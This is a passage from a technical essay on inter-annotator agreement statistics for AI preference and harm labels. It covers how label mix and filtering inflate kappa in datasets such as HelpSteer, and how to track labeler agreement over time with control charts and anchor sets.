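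Their conclusion about the labels is plausible, because the program that planted the faults also recorded what they were. The agreement figures add less support than they seem to, because someone who clicked "correct" on every record without looking would have matched about 98 percent of these verdicts. "Correct" was also the right verdict for the 46 records without faults that the auditors saw. Zuniga and colleagues describe no deliberately mislabeled records, which would have tested whether the auditors could catch an error. "Lower bound" is also misleading, since it implies that kappa underestimates the true level of agreement. Kappa measures how well people's verdicts distinguish items from one another, and almost all the records in this audit called for the same verdict.

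### The same labelers on a different mix

The mix of items can change kappa even if the people doing the work stay exactly as good as they were. Gwet demonstrates this by assuming that an answer key exists. Two raters each classify 90 percent of the positive cases correctly and 90 percent of the negative ones, and only the share of positive cases changes. If the positive cases are harmful responses, the results are:

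| Share of responses that are harmful | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.78 |

If a developer moved these labelers from provoked conversations, half of them harmful, to everyday ones, 5 percent of them harmful, kappa would drop from 0.64 to 0.25. Kappa on the harm flags could also fall without a change of source, because training that makes the model safer makes harmful responses rarer.

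Gwet considers this a defect. He thinks that people who are equally good at recognizing both kinds of case should get a high coefficient whether positive cases are common or rare. That is a reasonable standard for judging people, but less so for judging the data they produce. When 1 percent of 1,000 responses are harmful, each of these labelers catches 9 of the 10 harmful responses and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so 99 of each labeler's 108 flags are mistakes. A kappa of 0.07 understates the labelers' skill, which hasn't changed, but it is about right for their flags, which have become nearly useless as data.

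AC1 doesn't solve the problem of comparing batches either. It rises from 0.64 to 0.78 in the table although the raters haven't changed. Raw agreement stays constant only because Gwet made the raters equally good at both kinds of case. If they instead recognized 95 percent of harmless responses but only 70 percent of harmful ones, reducing the harmful share from half to 5 percent would raise raw agreement from 0.74 to 0.89 and lower kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. Without information about the mix, a manager could report either an improvement or a decline, depending on the statistic used.

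### Which preference labels are affected

These effects are largely absent from plain choices between A and B if the developer randomizes the order of the responses. A modest lean toward one side changes kappa only slightly. If both labelers in the earlier 200-pair example had chosen A 60 percent of the time, chance agreement would have been 0.52, and the same raw agreement of 0.73 would have given a kappa of 0.44 instead of 0.46.

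The protection depends on how the developer records the choices. Suppose every pair contains one response from an old model and one from a new model. Two labelers each prefer the new model 85 percent of the time, and they agree on 82 percent of the pairs. If the developer records their choices as A or B, with the order randomized, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.64. If the developer records the same choices as "old" or "new", chance agreement is 0.745 and kappa is 0.29. The first kappa measures agreement beyond coin flips, while the second measures agreement beyond what the labelers would reach if each picked the new model at random 85 percent of the time. A developer who wants to know whether people can tell which particular responses are better should look at both.

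Harm flags lack even this protection, because "yes" and "no" keep their meanings from one response to the next. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a system for testing language models with hostile prompts, judges decide whether a single response violates the expected behavior, which the paper contrasts with earlier work where judges compared two answers. The paper warns that when one verdict dominates, kappa can fall sharply even if the judges largely agree on the hard cases.

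A tie button reintroduces the imbalance into comparisons, because randomization keeps A and B equally common but doesn't affect how often labelers press "tie". If two labelers each call 10 percent of pairs ties and split the rest evenly, chance agreement is 0.415, and raw agreement of 0.73 gives a kappa of 0.54. If they each call 80 percent ties, chance agreement is 0.66, and the same raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.21. Switching to AC1 doesn't avoid the complication. In the 200-pair example, adding a tie button that nobody pressed would raise AC1 from 0.46 to 0.64, a larger increase than in S, while kappa would stay the same.

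Absolute scores, which labelers give to one response at a time, often cluster at the top of the scale. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) had two people rate 100 artificial user requests from 1 to 5 for how human they seemed. The raters averaged 4.79 and 4.73, gave identical scores 72.9 percent of the time, and never differed by more than a point. Zhang and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.67 and omit kappa because the scores are so concentrated. The published averages imply that about three-quarters of the scores were fives and most of the rest fours, which would put kappa at roughly 0.25. The raters plainly agreed that the requests seemed human, but there is much less evidence that they agreed on which requests seemed less human. A developer would need that second kind of agreement to train a model on the differences between scores.

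Other researchers have made the same switch. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 and its weighted version, AC2. Six of the rating items in that study had the same answer at least 85 percent of the time in at least one condition. Switching doesn't guarantee a high score. *Beyond Factual QA* (Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses AC2 for five-point ratings of questions and answers about mentoring, on the grounds that skewed scores can make Krippendorff's alpha misleading. Average AC2 was still only 0.35 to 0.43, depending on the quality being rated, and ranged by language from 0.26 for Hindi to 0.67 for Romanian.

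## How developers measure agreement, and how filtering raises it

Developers who publish their procedures typically screen candidates, have those who pass label the same items, compare their labels with each other's or with an expert's, and then retrain or remove people who fall below a cut-off. Some also discard labels, or whole items, on which people disagreed. This raises kappa whether or not it improves the data, because the remaining labels are the ones that agreed.

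### Screening, shared items and removal

In OpenAI's early project on summarizing Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers first compared many pairs of summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labelers, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labelers were paid to train on a shared set of pairs. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.

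Once the main work began, the researchers gave most pairs to only one labeler each, to collect as many labels as possible. But 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, the overlap set. The researchers used it to calculate agreement rates, which they considered "crude measures of quality", and to show labelers the cases where they disagreed. The researchers, who had written the instructions, also occasionally labeled pairs themselves to compare their choices with each labeler's. They fired the lowest performers and kept the good ones throughout the project.

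Developers can compare labelers who rarely judge the same items by giving them all a shared pool. If 40 labelers all judge the same 150 response pairs, that is enough overlap to calculate a separate kappa for any two labelers. However, this uses 6,000 labels to produce only 150 items of training data. Spreading the same 6,000 labels over 3,000 response pairs, with two labels each, produces far more training data, but the developer can then calculate little beyond a pooled coefficient.

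Screening usually measures agreement with experts, because new labelers have no peers to be compared with yet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes "soft cutoffs" of 75 percent agreement with the researchers, both for flagging sensitive text and for ranking responses. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. For the Polish preference data in *PLLuM* (2025), only labelers who met the project's thresholds for agreement with expert labels moved on to live work. Requirements were stricter for *D2VBench* (2026), which consists of everyday moral dilemmas rather than preference pairs. Labelers needed a master's degree, a score of 85 out of 100 on a closed-book test, and a kappa of at least 0.75 with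 expert labels on 50 items.

Fifty items is a short test. On a task with two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.75 would mean matching the experts on 44 of the 50. A candidate whose long-run agreement rate is exactly at that level would fail nearly half the time.

Removing labelers during the work requires enough shared items to judge them by. *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car advertisements, used a rule set in advance that flagged a labeler only for poor agreement with both the other labelers and a language model that had labeled the same records. The rule flagged nobody because the labelers had so few records in common. The developers then removed two of the 44 labeler accounts based on agreement with the model alone. One had a kappa of 0.03 with the model on six records, and the other had 0.23 on 24. Six records are far too few for a trustworthy kappa, but the developers also read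 the work and found that the labels from both accounts reflected a misreading of the task, such as linking the word "alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel.

Even when a removal is justified, the remaining labelers' kappa on the same items will be somewhat too high. If 40 labelers are equally good, some will still show poor agreement on any one overlap set by chance, and dropping them will raise the average on that set. A fresh overlap set, labeled after the removals, would show whether the improvement is real.

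### What OpenAI and Meta reported

In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two labelers chose the same summary 72 percent of the time, and labelers matched the researchers about 73 percent of the time. If the two labels are used about equally often, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.44 and 0.46. The 73 percent figure excludes comparisons on which either the labeler or the researcher was indifferent, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

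Agreement depended heavily on the difficulty of the comparison. Stiennon and colleagues report that the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65 percent of the time on the most difficult comparisons, and the most proficient agreed about 85 percent of the time on the easiest. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 to 80 percent, and rose to about 95 percent when they had discussed the comparisons. On one subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent agreement between researchers. The margins of error overlap, but the figures suggest that the labelers had come about as close to the researchers' judgments as the task allowed.

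InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The second group produced no training data and probably judged different comparisons, so the gap doesn't show that screening lowered agreement. Labelers also ranked between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. If one labeler ranks a response first and another ranks it last, they disagree on all eight pairs that contain it, for a single reason. Those 36 pairs are therefore much weaker evidence about agreement than 36 separate prompts.

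The agreement figures in *Llama 2* (2023) come from an evaluation of the finished model, not from the more than 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected to train its reward models. Three people compared the model's responses with those of rival models on a seven-point scale, and agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lower when the two models were about equally good and higher when one was clearly better. For the training data, the paper mentions only that labelers agreed more often on pairs with clearly different responses.

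Meta tested candidates' reading, writing and understanding of the guidelines. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, it is unclear whether the preference labelers took these tests or only the people who wrote example responses did. The number of labelers isn't public either.

Agreement is similar or lower in other preference data. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that labelers matched domain experts about 70 percent of the time, and a group of AI labelers about 64 percent. *PRE* (2024) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.30 for graded preferences between summaries, even after its developers removed the highest and lowest labels. They had asked for preferences only on pairs whose summaries had received equal scores, so the labelers were judging near ties.

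### Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, released for training reward models, have much higher published kappas. Nvidia also describes its filtering in enough detail to show where the high values came from.

For the second dataset, described by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, about 1,000 labelers scored single responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. At least three people scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, the vendor, Scale AI, brought in two more. The average of 3.41 labelers per response implies that this happened for about a fifth of them. Quadratic-weighted kappa rose at each stage:

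| Quality | Initial labels | After quality control | After dropping items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The first increase has several causes. Nvidia and the vendor clarified the guidelines, for example on how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, and at least two people reviewed each label. Both changes could have improved the labeling. But Nvidia also kept only the three labels that agreed most for each response, and the vendor removed the labels of people who were "untrusted" or who often disagreed with others. The published figures don't show how much of the increase came from better labeling and how much from this filtering.

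The second increase came entirely from selection, since no label changed. Nvidia dropped about 10 percent of the items because their remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.706 to 0.791. Kappa rose by nearly as much for correctness, which is almost perfectly correlated with helpfulness in this dataset, and by about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which are only weakly correlated with it. In total, Nvidia and the vendor excluded about half of the labels they had collected.

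Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa because their many labelers rarely labeled the same items, which is normally a reason to use a pooled coefficient. With so little overlap, each column of the table has to combine labels from many people, so the result is closer to a pooled coefficient than to a comparison of two labelers.

The same project collected direct preferences, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) later released in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five labelers graded each pair of responses from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero, so labelers had to favor one response unless they rejected both. Weighted kappa on the raw labels was 0.489.

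Nvidia then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, it would drop a pair labeled −3, −1, 2 and 3 because the closest three labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This removed 10 percent of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Finally, Nvidia averaged the three labels, rounded the result, and excluded the 22 percent of remaining pairs whose rounded average was zero. That left 7,118 pairs with a kappa of 0.878.

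The last step removes exactly those pairs on which the three chosen labelers disagreed about the winner. Because the scale has no zero, labels within two points of each other can favor different responses only if they are a mixture of −1 and 1, and the average of any such mixture of three labels rounds to zero. If an analyst then merged the grades into "response 1" and "response 2", agreement among the chosen labels would be 100 percent no matter how the labelers had graded.

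### Agreement from coin flips

A developer could get the same perfect score without labelers. Suppose the developer replaces the five labels on each preference pair with five coin flips. Any two flips match half the time, so kappa is about zero. Five flips always include at least three heads or three tails, so the developer can keep three matching flips for each pair and discard the other two. Kappa is then 1.

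This case is extreme because it assumes only two labels and five flips for every pair, while Nvidia's labelers used a graded scale and often numbered only three per item. A fairer comparison applies the rules of HelpSteer2-Preference to random labels. Suppose three people label each pair by choosing one of the six grades at random. Of the 216 equally likely combinations, 60 span two points or less. On those 60, quadratic-weighted kappa is between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on whether its weights count the step from −1 to 1 as one point or two. Excluding the pairs that average zero raises the range to between 0.77 and 0.86.

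After filtering, the kappas for Nvidia's real labels were 0.843 and 0.878, only slightly higher than those for random labels. The evidence that the labelers really agreed is the raw kappa and the low discard rate. The raw kappa was 0.489, whereas random labels would have had a kappa of zero. The first rule removed 10 percent of the pairs, whereas it would have removed 72 percent if the labels had been random. Wang and colleagues conclude that "weeding out outlier annotations is an effective way to improve agreement", but this is true of almost any set of labels.

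Some developers filter labels until agreement reaches a target. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset about how long everyday events last, five crowdworkers labeled each item. In each batch, the developers estimated every worker's competence with a statistical model, discarded all the labels from the lowest-scoring worker, and repeated this until Krippendorff's alpha reached at least 0.6. The final average was 0.68. Because this procedure guaranteed an alpha of at least 0.6, the number of workers discarded would be more informative than the average.

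### HelpSteer3 and the spread of the scale

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same filter to a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 labelers from 77 countries and regions. Weighted kappa was 0.890 overall, 0.894 to 0.897 for the general, science and code subsets, and 0.857 for the multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, but they publish kappas only for the filtered data, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

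HelpSteer3's table compares these values with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, which it lists at 9,125 pairs. But the 0.878 was calculated on only the 7,118 pairs left after the final exclusion. HelpSteer3's figures include pairs that average zero, so the comparable figure for HelpSteer2-Preference is 0.843.

The differences in kappa between subsets may also reflect how widely labelers spread their grades rather than how closely they agreed. The filter limits disagreement to two points in every subset, but labelers on the three subsets managed by Scale AI used the strong grades more often than those on the multilingual subset, which was managed by another vendor, Translated. When labels spread farther across the scale, chance would produce larger disagreements, so the same two-point differences give a higher weighted kappa. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might, explicitly or implicitly,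 train its labelers to give strong judgments, which would have raised kappa on its subsets, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

### Why developers filter

A reward model usually learns from one label per pair. If labelers split evenly, a developer who picks a winner anyway will be training on something close to a coin flip. Nvidia excluded pairs averaging zero for this reason, and it dropped those with wide disagreement because it could not estimate the preferred response with confidence. It also didn't assume that all disagreement was carelessness. In HelpSteer2, it tolerated differences of up to two points because some disagreement reflects individual taste, and it wanted to balance noise against the amount of data it kept. (Whether such filtering produces a better reward model is a separate question.)

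Collecting several labels for the same comparison can also make the final label more dependable. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. This is better evidence than a rise in agreement among the chosen labels, because the researchers' labels were not used to determine the majority choice.

Any developer with several labels per item could run a similar test by setting aside one label from each item at random, filtering the rest, and measuring how often the result matches the one set aside. In the example with five coin flips, the match rate would be 50 percent, however well the three chosen flips agreed. Real labels should match more often, though part of the improvement may come from dropping difficult items.

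### Comparing the published figures

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), including several of Nvidia's HelpSteer developers, studied disagreements in the unfiltered labels of two datasets. They attribute most of these disagreements to causes other than labeler error. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268. For HelpSteer2, they used all of the roughly 12,000 original pairs and inferred each labeler's preference by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's. Kappa was 0.389.

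| Source | Labels compared | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Choice between two summaries, training data | Raw agreement | 72% |
| InstructGPT paper | Labelers who produced the training data | Raw agreement | 72.6% |
| *Llama 2* | Seven-point comparisons of finished models | AC2 | 0.37–0.55 |
| *PRE* | Graded preferences on near ties, extremes removed | Alpha | 0.30 |
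| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref, graded preferences with ties, unfiltered | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2, differences between scores, unfiltered | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| *HelpSteer2* | Helpfulness of single responses, initial and final | Weighted kappa | 0.47, 0.79 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Graded preferences without ties, raw and final | Weighted kappa | 0.49, 0.88 |
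| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Graded preferences without ties, filtered | Weighted kappa | 0.89 |

Five of these values, from 0.39 to 0.88, come from HelpSteer2 and its preference labels, and all are for largely the same responses. Filtering explains much of the range, but not all of it. Two labelers can agree on scores for single responses because they both recognize that some prompts produced two bad answers, but that doesn't help them decide which answer was better. Subtracting one score from the other removes this shared judgment and leaves the errors in both scores. For a developer who wants to train on choices between responses, 0.39 or 0.49 is therefore more relevant than 0.79.

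### The vendor's threshold of 0.6

Buyers who follow common advice will expect higher agreement than the unfiltered figures show. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data*, a guide from a company that sells labeling tools and services, treats a kappa or alpha below roughly 0.6 as a sign that labelers interpreted the task differently. When two labels are used equally often, a kappa of 0.6 means 80 percent raw agreement. None of the unfiltered kappas in the table reaches 0.6, and OpenAI's researchers reached it only on their easiest comparisons or after discussing the comparisons.

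A vendor that has to deliver agreement of 0.6 can train its labelers better, but it can also supply easier pairs, let labelers confer, or discard disagreements before delivery. The buyer would see the same number in each case. Label Studio's guide addresses part of this problem, warning that shared habits can inflate agreement and that datasets full of easy comparisons are less useful for training. It advises buyers to request the guidelines, agreement scores for each task, and the share of pairs that were near ties, and to ask what leads the vendor to remove a labeler.

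It also recommends a paid pilot of 200 to 500 pairs, on which the buyer calculates agreement independently. This is useful only if the buyer receives every label, including those the vendor would normally discard. Even then, a vendor whose true kappa is 0.6 could easily score between about 0.49 and 0.71 on 200 pairs, so a narrow pass or fail is weak evidence of the vendor's true agreement.

### What a reported kappa has to include

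A kappa for preference data is hard to interpret without the following details:

- **Items:** how many there were, how the developer chose them, and how many were near ties. If they came from rankings, the number of separate prompts matters as well as the number of pairs.
- **Labels:** the options on the screen, including any tie button, and whether the analyst merged grades, subtracted scores or left out indifferent answers.
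- **Coefficient and weights:** which version of kappa the analyst used, and how it weighted graded disagreements.
- **People:** how many labelers judged each item, whether they worked independently, and whether the figure includes those whom the developer later removed.
- **Filtering:** kappa before and after, with the share of labels and items discarded at each step.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* meets most of these requirements. Because Nvidia published the raw kappa and the discard rates, readers can see how much of the 0.878 kappa came from filtering.

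## Tracking kappa over time

A kappa published with a dataset describes finished work. To notice a problem while people are still labeling, a developer needs a separate kappa for each week or batch, and an estimate of how much those values would vary if nothing had changed. The OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia papers discussed earlier report agreement for whole datasets or parts of them, and none reports kappa over time for preference labelers. Vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, so developers may well track it privately.

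Recalculating kappa every week on all the labels so far is a poor way to track drift, because older labels dilute recent changes. If kappa has been 0.46 for 12 weeks and then drops to 0.36 and stays there, the cumulative figure will still be 0.435 after four weeks at the lower level. The longer a project has run, the more slowly this figure responds.

### Seven batches of Setswana tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) records in detail how kappa fell during a different task, judging sentiment. Three students each labeled the same 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, discussing their disagreements between rounds, and then labeled the rest in seven batches of 500. The software recorded when they made each label.

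Abdulmumin and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's free-marginal kappa, which extends Bennett's S to several labelers. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. Cumulative kappa was still 0.76 at the end, which counts as "excellent" on the scale they used. Sampling error can't explain the fall, because with 500 tweets and three labels on each, it is only about 0.04 either way in the last batch.

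Even 0.76 overstates agreement beyond chance, because Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one fifth for the five available labels, although the students rarely used two of them. Judging by the published label counts, Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for how often people use each label, would have been roughly 0.70, below the cut-off for "excellent".

The researchers then searched the logs for an explanation. One possibility was "autopilot", in which a tired labeler keeps repeating the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the students also produced more runs of five or longer from the fifth batch on, when kappa fell most.

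But run length also depends on how often a labeler uses each label. For items in random order, the average run is 1 / (1 − the sum of the squared label shares). The dataset's overall mix gives about 1.6, and a mix of 55 percent neutral, 35 percent negative and 10 percent positive gives about 1.8, even if the labeler is just as attentive. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run exceeds 1.8. That threshold would be useless for choices between A and B, because a careful labeler's runs average 2 if the developer randomizes the order of the responses. The same labeler will also have about six runs of five or longer in every 200 choices.

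Faster labeling didn't explain the fall in kappa. The typical time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the biggest speed-up came between the first two batches, when kappa was stable. The students also labeled the tweets they agreed on about as fast as the ones they disagreed on.

Kappa also varied little with the two measures of difficulty. It was 0.757 both for tweets that language-identification software classified as Setswana and for those it classified as more likely to be in another language. It was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest. But these are weak measures of how hard a tweet's sentiment is to judge. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, with 1,448 cases compared with 420 for the next most common pair of labels. The researchers attribute them partly to indirect or ironic political commentary,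 so a later batch with more irony could have had a lower kappa even if the students worked as before.

### Did the delay between labels matter?

The strongest association was with timing. Abdulmumin and colleagues grouped the tweets by the time between the first and last student's label:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
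| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. University deadlines would then explain the decline, because the students spread their work over more days as tests approached. The average gap between labels of the same tweet was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh.

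That pattern makes the effect of timing hard to separate from everything else that changed between March and May. Tweets with short gaps probably came mostly from the early batches, when the students had just finished training, and tweets with long gaps from the later ones, so growing boredom would produce the same table. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would be a better test, but the published table pools the batches. Agreement in the two middle groups was no lower after several hours than after several minutes, which doesn't fit a gradual effect of time very well, though both groups are small.

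The 0.98 may also be partly due to the students talking to one another. They disagreed in only about 40 of some 2,700 pairwise comparisons, on a task that the researchers themselves consider ambiguous. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but all three reached the same tweet within a minute 901 times. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, they had to stay within a few tweets of one another to do this, so they may have been sitting together and talking. The logs contain no evidence that they talked. If they did, the early kappas were too high, and part of the apparent decline was a return to independent judgment.

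Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all labelers finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, which is harmless and may help. They also suggest live online sessions in which all labelers work on the same items. These sessions would probably raise kappa, but if they do so by letting labelers influence each other, kappa is no longer a check on their work.

Three students labeling tweets differ greatly from a workforce comparing chatbot responses, so we can't infer much about preference labeling from the size of the fall. But Abdulmumin and colleagues note that an earlier sentiment project in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá also reported declining agreement from batch to batch, without investigating why.

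### How many shared pairs a weekly kappa needs

The students all labeled every tweet. A developer who sends only some preference pairs to a second labeler will get a noisier series. The standard error of kappa, the typical distance between a sample's kappa and the value the same labelers would reach on a very large number of similar pairs, is approximately

standard error = √(raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / number of pairs) / (1 − chance agreement)

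With 73 percent raw agreement, chance agreement of one half and an overlap set of 200 pairs, the standard error of kappa is 0.063. About 95 percent of sample kappas fall within two standard errors of the true value, so that week's kappa is 0.46 plus or minus 0.12. Two weekly values can easily differ by as much as 0.17 when nothing has changed.

Suppose true kappa then falls to 0.36, which means that raw agreement falls from 73 to 68 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this with an ordinary significance test, the developer needs

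(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.73 × 0.27 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 0.05² ≈ 1,300

shared pairs before the fall and as many again after it. In this formula, 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5 percent, 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent, and 0.05 is the drop in raw agreement. Smaller overlap sets do much worse:

| Shared pairs in each period | Margin of error around a kappa of 0.46 | Chance of detecting a fall to 0.36 |
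|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.25 | 9% |
| 200 | ±0.12 | 20% |
| 500 | ±0.08 | 41% |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | 69% |
| 1,300 | ±0.05 | 80% |

At 200 pairs a week, collecting 1,300 pairs takes six and a half weeks, longer than the small contract in Lambert's account, which lasts about six. If the developer already knows the earlier level precisely from a long stable period, about 640 new pairs are enough, but collecting them still takes more than three weeks.

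Kappa is noisier for individual labelers. If 200 pairs a week get two labels each and 40 people share the work evenly, each person labels only ten of those pairs. A kappa based on ten pairs has a margin of error of more than 0.5, so weekly rankings of labelers by kappa mostly reflect chance.

These figures apply only if the pairs are independent. The true margin is wider when several pairs come from a single ranking or the same few prompts appear repeatedly.

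### Control charts

Control charts, which manufacturers have long used to monitor production, suit a weekly kappa better than a single test does. In the simplest version, the developer plots each week's value and draws limits three standard errors above and below the usual level. These are called three-sigma limits, after the Greek letter engineers use for the standard error. The developer investigates any week whose kappa falls outside them.

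With 200 shared pairs a week, the limits at three standard errors around 0.46 are 0.27 and 0.65. They produce a false alarm about once in 370 weeks if kappa is stable. But if kappa falls to 0.36, only about 9 percent of weekly values will be below 0.27, so the developer will wait eleven weeks on average for the first one. Limits at two standard errors shorten the wait to about three weeks but produce a false alarm every 22 weeks. The developer can also pay for more shared pairs. With 400 a week, limits at three standard errors detect the same fall in about four weeks.

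The simple chart is slow to reveal a decline because it compares only one week at a time with the usual level. Five mediocre weeks in a row are much stronger evidence of a decline than one, even if none of them is alarming. A **cumulative-sum chart** keeps a running sum of the shortfalls. To detect a fall of about 0.10 from the usual kappa of 0.46, the developer subtracts half that amount from 0.46, which gives 0.41. This allowance keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Each week the developer subtracts the new kappa from 0.41 and adds the result to the sum, resetting the sum to zero if it becomes negative. When the sum passes a chosen limit, such as 0.20, the developer investigates.

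An **exponentially weighted moving-average chart** blends each new value with the previous average. If the newest week counts for 20 percent, the average has only a third of the standard error of a single week. The developer can therefore put the limits much closer, at about 0.40 and 0.52. Here are both calculations for five invented weeks after a fall:

| Week | Kappa | Cumulative sum (limit 0.20) | Moving average (lower limit 0.40) |
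|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Both charts cross their limits in the fifth week, although no single value comes near the simple chart's limit of 0.27. After a fall of this size, either chart takes about five weeks on average to cross its limit.

With these settings, the cumulative sum wrongly indicates a decline about once in 800 weeks, much the same as the simple chart's lower limit. Lowering the cumulative sum's limit from 0.20 to 0.10 cuts the average wait to detect a decline to under three weeks, but causes a false alarm about once a year.

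One false alarm a year is tolerable for a single chart, but if the developer kept a chart with that false-alarm rate for each of 40 labelers, the charts would wrongly flag someone about every ten days. When an alarm can lead to someone losing a contract, the developer should look more closely at that person's labels before taking any other action.

The calculations also assume that the developer knows the usual kappa exactly. If the true kappa was 0.42 all along but the first few weeks happened to average 0.46, the cumulative sum would pass 0.20 about every 30 weeks instead of every 800, even though no one's work had changed. An error of this size is quite possible, because a starting value estimated from four weeks of 200 pairs each has a margin of error of 0.06.

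Ordinary variation in kappa can come from changes in who is labeling as well as from sampling error. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports on a project in which people looked for arguments with unstated parts. Agreement ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches under the same guidelines, and the paper attributes the range mainly to which people had labeled each batch. In a workforce with changing shifts, limits calculated from the standard error alone would be too narrow. It is safer to estimate the normal spread from about a dozen uneventful weeks, or to keep a separate chart for a fixed group of labelers.

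### Fresh pairs and anchor sets

A control chart can show that agreement has changed, but identifying the causes takes other evidence. In RLHF, the items change whenever the developer updates the language model that writes the responses. As the model improves, the two responses in a pair may become harder to tell apart.

An anchor set is a few hundred preference pairs that the developer keeps unchanged and mixes, unmarked, into the work of later periods. Because the pairs stay the same, a lasting change in agreement on them suggests that the labelers or their working conditions have changed. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend something similar, relabeling a small fixed set from the training batch at the start of each new batch. But a small set has the large margins of error shown in the earlier table, so it can reveal only drastic changes.

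Using the same pairs each week also removes the noise that arises when one random sample happens to contain more easy pairs than another. If labelers agree 95 percent of the time on half the pairs and 51 percent of the time on the rest, an anchor set needs about a quarter fewer pairs than fresh samples do to detect the same change.

The anchor set can't replace fresh pairs, however. Labelers who see the same responses every month may start to remember them, so the developer may need to rotate several sets. The responses also become dated, and a labeler who can easily rank two clumsy answers from last year's model may struggle with two good answers from this year's. The developer therefore needs fresh pairs to measure how dependable the new training data is, as well as the anchor set to check whether labelers still apply the instructions as they did before.

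If all the items exist when the project starts, shuffling them is a safeguard that takes less work, because each batch is then a random sample of the whole. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two people labeled items in random order. For recent papers, one of them marked 5.6 percent as "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, but the person had labeled the two batches on different days. With shuffled items, such a jump is more likely to come from the labeler than from the material. These rates can be plotted without a second label for any item.

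### How the choice of anchors can imitate drift

Developers can avoid a false decline in agreement by choosing the anchor set at random from all the pairs. If they include only pairs on which the original labelers agreed, because these seem to have a dependable answer, agreement starts at 100 percent and will appear to decline, since some of the original matches were luck. In the example with easy and hard pairs, the same labelers working just as well would match on only about 80 percent of those pairs the second time.

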